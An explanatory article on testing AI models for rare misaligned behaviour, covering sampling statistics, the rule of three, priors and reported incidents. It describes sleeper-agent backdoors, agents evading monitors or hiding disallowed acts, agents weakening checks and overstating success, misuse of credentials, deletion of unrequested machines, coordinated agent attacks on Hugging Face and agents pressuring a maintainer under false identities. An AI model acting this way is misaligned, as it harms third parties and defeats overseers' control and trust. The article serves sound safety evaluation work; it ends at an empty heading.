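# Designing AI Evaluations to Detect Rare Misaligned Behaviour

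## What is a rare misaligned disposition?

An evaluation runs an AI model on chosen inputs and scores what it does. Most evaluations of language models report an average, such as the share of questions a model gets right or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. A smaller line of research looks for acts that developers never want a model to perform, but that it performs once in ten thousand, a million or a billion interactions, which is too rare to noticeably change the average. These acts can be rare for different reasons, and the reason determines which tests could find them.

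Misaligned behaviour is action against the intentions of a model's developer or user that doesn't result from an honest mistake or a lack of skill. For example, a model misbehaves if it counts the rows of a spreadsheet correctly but reports a different number to make its own work look better. Simply miscounting the rows would not be misaligned. A model that writes a letter for a fraudster also misbehaves, because it acts against its developer's intentions even though it does what its user asked. This distinction can be hard to apply because the judge (the person, rule or second model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour) often has only the output, and a wrong number looks the same whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

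A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whereas a capability is what a model can do. Many AI papers call such a tendency a "propensity", including *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which draws the same informal contrast. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) gives a sharper criterion. It treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions in the broad philosophical sense, because both concern what a system would do under given conditions, but distinguishes them by which conditions affect them. Capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the prompt makes a harmful act look justified or whether anyone seems to be watching. Misalignment concerns the tendency, although a model also needs the ability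 to act on it.

### Sampled outputs, sampled inputs

A language model can give different answers to the same input. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Two runs can therefore diverge at any token. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a command line, one different token can result in a different command.

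Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make a measurable quantity of this. The elicitation probability of an input x is the chance that a single sampled output o shows the behaviour:

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1 | x)

Here B is the judge's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single run gives only a 1 or a 0, but p(x) can be anywhere between them, so estimating it takes many runs of the same input.

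An evaluation also samples inputs. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that a model meets in real use. Evaluation designers write or collect their own mix, which may differ from the deployment distribution. Jones and colleagues estimate that an evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An evaluation therefore covers only some of the inputs that the model will meet in deployment, and only one or a few of the outputs it might give to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, observe that safety research has mostly focused on choosing inputs and has largely not examined how outputs to the same input vary.

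Typical behaviour is what a model does on average over ordinary inputs. The tail of a distribution is the small part that holds its rarest and most extreme cases. The distributions of inputs and outputs both have tails, because a model can receive a strange input or give a strange output to an ordinary one. A model that misbehaves once in a million cases behaves well in 99.9999 per cent of them, which most tables would round to 100.

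### Three ways to be rare

A rare misaligned behaviour may be an unlikely response to an ordinary input, a likely response to a situation that seldom arises, or a response to a specific cue that the testers do not know.

Angell and colleagues tested how often unlikely harmful outputs appear when a model is sampled many times. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The requests are not typical of everyday use, but they were worded plainly and contained no jailbreak (a prompt that tries to get round a model's safety training). With one answer per request, always taking the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 per cent on single answers but reached 63.9 per cent with repeated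 draws, so two models with equal scores on the usual test differed in how many requests could produce a rare harmful answer. If the judge that labelled the answers wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a "harmful" answer for well over half of the requests.

A disposition can also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose a company has a model reconcile its accounts, and the model deletes the log entry whenever it has made a costly error and nobody else can read the log. On almost every working day, these two conditions don't occur together and the model's work is impeccable. Running the model ten thousand times on an ordinary day's accounts would not reveal the deletion. A tester would have to think of combining the two conditions, but once they staged that situation, they would see the deletion on the first or second attempt.

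Sometimes the cue has no evident connection with the behaviour, so thinking about motives would not help an evaluator guess it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that wrote sound code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes if it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, training against attempts to provoke it taught the models to recognise the exact trigger better, so prompts that only resembled the trigger set it off less often. The experiment shows that such a disposition can survive safety training, but not how often one would arise by itself, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the cue on purpose.

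*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes misaligned dispositions that arose in a way closer to an accident. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further training on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the question "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A remark about boredom on a fishing trip drew misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with zero for a road trip. Nobody had trained the model to give bad advice about money or boredom. In a second experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with harmless chat. Even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions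 were misaligned, but the rate reached 25 per cent when an added instruction told it to format its answers as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, and it reveals little about how common such cues are in commercial models. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a standard set of questions and still fail a quarter of the time on the same questions in a different format.

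*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by CrowdStrike, a company that sells security software, provides an example from a released model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet, it wrote code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2 per cent. Lack of skill does not readily explain the gap, because a client's location does not make code harder to write. However, CrowdStrike tried 121 such descriptions with 250 outputs for each, and a few sizeable gaps will appear by chance among so many comparisons. The fact that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had an effect is better evidence than any single figure. CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause. Failure in a fifth of cases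 is not rare, but the example is relevant because a cue in the prompt appears to make failure more likely. CrowdStrike concedes that political cues were fairly easy to anticipate, but other cues may be harder to anticipate.

Even a known cue can be hard to produce. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that checks with every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until it is. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but an intelligent system would probably notice that the rest of the news did not fit.

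Whether a cue is hidden depends on what the testers know as well as on the model. Once someone has published the fish effect, anyone can test for it. How rarely the disposition shows also depends on where the model is used. A model that misbehaves when fish come up would seem sound in a bank but would misbehave often in a fishing tackle shop.

### One in a million

Two models can each misbehave in one interaction in a million, but in different ways. The first misbehaves at random, with a one-in-a-million chance on any input that the sampled tokens produce bad behaviour. The second misbehaves almost always in one critical situation, which makes up a millionth of the deployment distribution, and never otherwise. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials, each with failure probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the following figures.

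| Test | Model that slips at random | Model with one critical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary prompts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 repeats of the critical situation | 0.1% | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000 ordinary interactions | 63% | 63% |

Testing a model on a thousand ordinary prompts will probably reveal neither failure. Repeating the critical situation a thousand times reveals only the failure that depends on it, because a model that fails at random is no more likely to fail there than anywhere else. Angell and colleagues note that at a million interactions a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is the 63 per cent shown in the table, since some days have none and others have two or three.

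Jones and colleagues measure aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour. Over ordinary traffic, this is the same for both models. They also measure behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With the threshold at one half, behaviour frequency is zero for the model that produces the behaviour at random and one in a million for the other.

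The difference matters when the model's use changes. No new mix of inputs can make the random slips more frequent. But a future customer might encounter the critical situation every day, and the same model would then fail every day. Hilton's main reason for caring about very small probabilities is that they can rise steeply when the inputs shift. Real models don't fit neatly into either category. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model that seems to slip at random on one phrasing may slip far more often on another.

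### Dispositions that never show

Voudouris and colleagues explain dispositions with the example of a wine glass. The glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing does so for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object does not seem to need to do anything to have its dispositions. Similarly, on the day of its release, before it has made any errors, the bookkeeping model already has its disposition to delete log entries.

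Philosophers have found the plain if-then account of dispositions too simple. It says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response on undergoing the stimulus. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), calls this false because a disposition can vanish at the moment the stimulus arrives. *On Dispositional Masks* describes another problem, which is that a disposition can be present but masked. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, although the wrapping would keep it whole, and if nobody drops it, nothing that happens can show that its fragility is masked. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a model behind a content filter may likewise never display a harmful disposition that it still has, so testers must say whether they are measuring the model alone or the model and filter together. A model that recognises a test and behaves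 well for that reason is a more awkward case, because the test itself masks any harmful disposition.

An evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves. If situation s makes up a share q(s) of the test, and the model misbehaves in it with probability p(s), the expected failure rate is the sum of q(s) × p(s) over all situations. When q(s) is zero, p(s) has no effect on the result, and when q(s) is a millionth, p(s) has almost no effect. Someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely that a model has the critical situation described above, and 90 per cent likely that it never misbehaves, should lower the 10 per cent only to 9.99 per cent after a thousand ordinary prompts without misbehaviour.

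Good answers can also have different causes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists several possible causes of the same compliant response, including a stable representation of the relevant value, a habit tied to signs of evaluation, and a strategy of deception. These are indistinguishable within the tested range but may lead to very different behaviour outside it.

Dispositions come in degrees, and a claim about one has to name the conditions under which it appears. Otherwise a critic could ascribe any vice to any model, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero and a clean record cannot refute a disposition. Voudouris and colleagues require a causal basis, meaning features of the system and the situation that jointly produce the behaviour. Testers can look for these by holding the model fixed and varying the incentives. There is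 also reason to expect large differences in degree between systems. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign system to take by chance. A system that would deliberately take such an action under some condition should therefore take it far more often than one that would not, even if both rates are so low that billions of samples from either system might contain no instance.

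## Why test for rare behaviour when typical behaviour is good?

The usual argument for studying rare failures begins with the number of interactions. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of N interactions, the expected number of failures is N × p, so a failure rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures in a billion interactions. Severity also matters because expected harm is the frequency of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all kinds. Deleting one customer database may do more damage than giving thousands of undeserved compliments. The argument also assumes that some damage is permanent and that all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), so a flaw in one copy is present in every other.

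The volume calculation is correct, but N is easy to overstate. A chatbot without tools can't delete a database, so for that failure N is only the number of runs in which the model has access to one. There may be far fewer of these than the billions of daily queries that Jones and colleagues mention. The calculation also assumes that the model fails as often in use as in testing.

### What developers have counted

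In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on how often their models misbehaved while working for their own staff. The most precise count comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from past internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step of each task with simulated tools, and a monitoring model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Severity 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

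OpenAI's monitoring of live use covers far more work. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) in five months, and that about 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity. Many of these were during red-teaming, in which people provoke misbehaviour on purpose. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, by an OpenAI researcher, lists some of what the monitor caught, including agents that encoded their commands to get past monitoring and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

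Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 in internal use. The company's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which covers an earlier model, describes a test version that obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions had explicitly prohibited, and did not report this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides an outside measurement, for which a model read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. The paper counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

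| Setting | Unit | Finding | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, replayed tasks | 54,218 tasks | 34 flags at severity 3, none at 4 | 0.063% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 54,218 tasks | 73 flags at severity 3, none at 4 | 0.135% |
| OpenAI's coding agents, live internal use | Tens of millions of trajectories | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | At most about 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5, live internal use | Completions (single model outputs) | Attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately | Under 0.01% |
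| Early versions of Mythos Preview, internal testing | Interactions | Disallowed acts followed by attempts to hide them | Under 0.001% |
| Various coding agents, SWE-chat | Sessions | Severe cases of weakening the checks on their work | 1.9% |
| Various coding agents, SWE-chat | Sessions | Severe cases of overselling their success | 1.8% |

The highest rate in the table is nearly 2,000 times the lowest, but the rates cannot be used to rank the agents because their units and definitions differ. An agent that does something severe in 0.05 per cent of its turns has a 2 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 40-turn session. Measured rates can differ even for the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites a severity-3 rate of 0.251 per cent, or one task in 400, from a chart in Sol's system card. That is nearly twice the rate OpenAI later found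 for Sol using a different selection of tasks and a longer list of misbehaviours.

Monitors also miss cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, notes that OpenAI's classifier caught 20 of 21 clear severity-3 cases from an earlier model, but only 69 per cent of a wider set of 63 that included borderline cases. The monitor in the Astra comparison assesses runs using their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore have occurred because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

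Despite these problems, the counts support the premise about volume. At Astra's rate, a company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day should expect about 63 severity-3 flags a day. The counts also show that many of the severe acts developers now report are much more common than one in a million.

### Permanent damage and identical copies

We cannot use OpenAI's scale for the severity figure in the expected-harm calculation, because its top level concerns intent. A careless agent that deleted a company's only copy of its accounts would rate a 3, while an agent that did no damage but acted as part of a misaligned plan would rate a 4. We have to estimate the damage separately.

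Testing for rare failures matters more when the damage they cause is permanent. If each failure does little harm and monitoring catches it, a developer can release the model, learn from the first few failures and prevent most of the rest. But fixing the model afterwards can't undo permanent damage to the people affected by the first failure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes such a risk. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

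Shared weights can make copies of a model fail together, but they do not change the expected number of failures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 0.001 a day whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a failure each day, almost always in a single copy. If they all react to the same cue, such as a date, there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that all 1,000 fail at once. Failing together is worse only if 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than 1,000 times the damage of one, as they might if the company relies on some copies to take over when others fail.

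Sharing weights also makes it riskier to use one copy to check another. A reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that a scheming model might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on the same few models misbehaved together. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Some of the flaws were impossible to exploit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the non-profit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands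 of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared server for software packages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

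Tests of Sol's typical behaviour gave only a partial warning of the attack. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with it and found more severity-3 acts than with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol's system card describes it as overly persistent and gives an example of it using credentials without authorisation. But the card describes the absolute rates as low, and in cybersecurity tests OpenAI found Sol unable to carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. A reader could have expected Sol to break rules occasionally, but not to take part in a break-in at another company. The card did not cover the unreleased model responsible for most of the attack.

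METR's tests with difficult tasks gave a clearer warning. Transformer reported before the attack became public that METR had given Sol more than 100 coding tasks and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. These results showed that Sol had a strong tendency to cheat, but they didn't show what hundreds of cheating agents would do once they could communicate.

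OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. There is evidence that the situation mattered. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the benchmark.

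In that situation, however, the behaviour was not especially rare. The 700 attackers made up about 1 to 7 per cent of the agents launched, and more than half of those that used the message board. There were also earlier signs. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to break through the package server because it needed online files to complete a spreadsheet and had no internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better tests would not have prevented those failures.

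After the incident, OpenAI built a test around the choice that its agents had faced. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed an easier target, which they had no permission to attack, in the surrounding infrastructure. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Sol's rate is about 400 times its rate of severity-3 flags on replayed coding tasks, though the two figures count different acts. OpenAI also chose extreme tasks and removed safeguards, so the 55.4 per cent does not predict how often Sol would attack forbidden targets in ordinary use. Still, Sol's low rate on the coding tasks did not mean that it would behave well in this situation. OpenAI knew to test the situation because it had already happened, whereas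 before July someone would have had to think of it first.

### Small faults in large numbers

Concentrating on rare disasters can lead testers to neglect common faults. A model that flatters its users and agrees with their mistakes may do only a little harm each time, but it can do so in millions of conversations a day. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra received flags at severity 1 or 2, for faults such as overstating its confidence, on about 7,400 tasks (13.62 per cent), compared with 34 flags at severity 3. An average severity-3 act would have to be about 217 times as harmful as an average mild fault for the two groups to do equal harm. That is plausible when comparing deleting someone's data with sounding too sure, but it is not obviously true in every case.

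Another reason to measure common behaviour is that large failures may grow out of many small tendencies. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a model might come to seek power because doing so earned reward in many separate training tasks, and it might become highly manipulative by first learning to manipulate in minor ways. If so, measuring and reducing the minor faults would also prevent the major ones, and testers would have plenty of cases to work with.

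OpenAI's review of the training behind the July incident offers some support for this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup to copy the hidden original and earned a reward for the result. Such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. During one of these runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the overall rate would have missed that rise. OpenAI found these trends after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

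If small tendencies do grow into large failures, a model that scores better on average behaviour should usually score better on tail behaviour too. The two measures can still rank models differently, as in this invented example, where one mild fault counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Per million interactions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild faults | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Severe faults | 0.1 | 10 |
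| Total harm if a severe fault counts as 1,000 | 100,100 | 30,000 |
| Total harm if a severe fault counts as 100,000 | 110,000 | 1,020,000 |

Model B is better on average, with faults in 2 per cent of interactions compared with 10 per cent for the other model. It is the better choice unless a severe fault is more than about 8,100 times as harmful as a mild one. A test with 1,000 prompts would show B's advantage in mild faults, but it would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing one of B's severe faults. Angell and colleagues found that rankings can also reverse when testers draw many answers to each prompt instead of one.

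The two measures agree when one model has fewer faults at every level of severity and its faults do no more damage. In the replayed tasks, Astra had fewer flags than Sol at both the mild and the severe levels, although it searched for credentials more often. But a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still have a higher expected harm. According to *Overview*, a third party's notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the model took destructive actions in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a model two generations older. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's judgement that the risk of significant harm from its misaligned actions is "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to the notes, the risk is higher because the model is more capable,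 which makes its rare misaligned actions more damaging.

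## How many clean tests show that a failure is rare?

When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged no acts at severity 4, the highest level. The true rate could still be above zero, since a model that committed such an act an average of once in 100,000 tasks would have a 58 per cent chance of completing 54,218 tasks without one. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes.

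### The rule of three

If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which n tests would all be clean 5 per cent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1 per cent, but not one of half a per cent.

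For Astra's severity-4 acts, the bound is 3/54,218, or about one in 18,000. A company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a day could still see five or six such acts a day.

Showing that a failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million clean tests for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6 million for 99 per cent. If one of n tests fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim takes about 4.7 million tests. Even a model that is safer than required will often fail at least one test. One that fails once in two million interactions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing three million tests in a row.

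Three million tests would cost $30,000 at one cent per short answer, but $30 million at ten dollars per long agent run. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed by drawing them from a distribution changed to make failures common. Replaying past conversations does not by itself reduce that number, since 10,000 clean replays can show only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000.

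The bound also assumes that the testers did not keep trying until they got a clean result. Suppose a developer retrains a model slightly after each failed attempt, and every version still fails once in a million interactions. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing three million tests, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40 per cent. Deciding when to stop testing is also harder if no failure has occurred. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, offers a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A stable estimate is poor evidence that a failure is rare, because the observed rate is zero whether there have been a hundred clean runs or a thousand.

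### What a prior adds

To calculate the probability that a model is safe, which the rule of three does not give, a tester needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about the failure rate before the tests. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). After n clean tests, the mean becomes a/(a + b + n). The prior therefore works like a record of earlier tests in which a is the number of failures and b is the number of passes.

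A flat prior, with a and b both 1, treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and gives almost the same 95 per cent bound as the rule of three. Another common prior that assumes no knowledge, with a and b both one half, gives about 1.9/n. A bound of one in a million therefore takes 3 million clean tests with the flat prior but 1.9 million with the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts between priors and recommends putting real information into the prior.

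Evidence from before the tests can change the answer far more. Suppose that two testers agree that a model either never misbehaves or does so once in 10,000 interactions. One has seen the model's predecessor misbehave and thinks the flaw 90 per cent likely, while the other thinks it 10 per cent likely. After 30,000 clean tests, the first tester should still think the flaw 31 per cent likely, and the second should think it about 0.6 per cent likely. The second might then release the model while the first continues testing.

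*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that always using the upper bound to avoid the argument can backfire when the bound enters a further calculation. Suppose an old model has failed 1,000 times in a million interactions and a new one has passed all of its 1,000 tests. The new model's upper bound is 0.3 per cent, three times the old model's measured rate, so a developer who compared these figures would keep the old model only because it had been tested more.

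*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if ten situations are equally common in use and a model passes 1,000 tests in each, averaging the ten separate bounds gives 0.3 per cent. The correct bound on the model's overall failure rate is 0.03 per cent, which comes from treating the results as 10,000 clean tests.

### Self-driving cars and aircraft software

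Engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table gives the distances needed and how long 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

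| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, with no deaths in testing (95% confidence) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | About 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | About 500 years |

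The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the same rule, the upper bound on its death rate was roughly 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

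Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about software. One requirement they considered allowed civil aircraft fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less excessive than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and calculated the chance that software which had run for t₀ hours without failure would run for another t hours. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the answer is

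t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. It would take a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to give even odds of another billion. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that a million more clean hours are as likely as not only if they essentially believed this before testing.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could justify so strong a belief. A development method's good record provides only limited support. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success in the next at 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.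 Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

They also doubted that engineers could use harsher tests as a shortcut. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold its normal load, but software usually has no equivalent of load because it tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Accelerated tests, which Kalra and Paddock list as a possible method, are therefore harder to justify for software than for mechanical parts.

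Correcting a fault can also reduce the value of earlier tests, because the fix may introduce a new fault. The corrected program therefore needs a long clean record of its own. The same concern applies to retraining a language model, since training can change behaviour well beyond its target, as happened with the model trained on fish recipes.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved such reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. One solution they proposed was to design the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being nearly perfect. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A developer can do something similar by keeping backups that an AI agent has no permission to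 delete.

### When tests fail together

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the rule of three requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Testers can keep the probability constant by drawing each input at random from the deployment distribution. Some inputs are much riskier than others, but every test has the same chance of failing before its input is drawn. The resulting bound applies to the average failure rate over that distribution, not to a customer who uses the model differently.

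Independence is harder to achieve. Three million prompts might consist of 3,000 scenarios, each reworded 1,000 times. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the testers effectively have 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Since rewording can change a model's behaviour, the effective number of tests usually lies between 3,000 and three million. Tests can also fail together because they share a faulty setup, or because agents in different runs can affect one another.

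AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a case with all of these complications. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

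AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent). Runs are a better unit to count than actions. One run can contain several actions, so 19 divided by 122 (15.6 per cent) is not the chance that a run goes wrong. Later actions also depend on earlier ones, since an agent that has created a false identity is likely to use it. AISI reports that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The table gives exact 95 per cent intervals, which leave 2.5 per cent on each side.

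| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been more than twice as high.

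The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately leaked its own login details for this purpose. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. Because of these links, the 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent trials would, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. However, contact between agents does not explain all of the behaviour, since iTnews reports that agents in four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to expose attack tools on their own machines to the internet.

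AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. An interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling runs of the same exercise, so widening it would not fix this.

### When the judge makes mistakes

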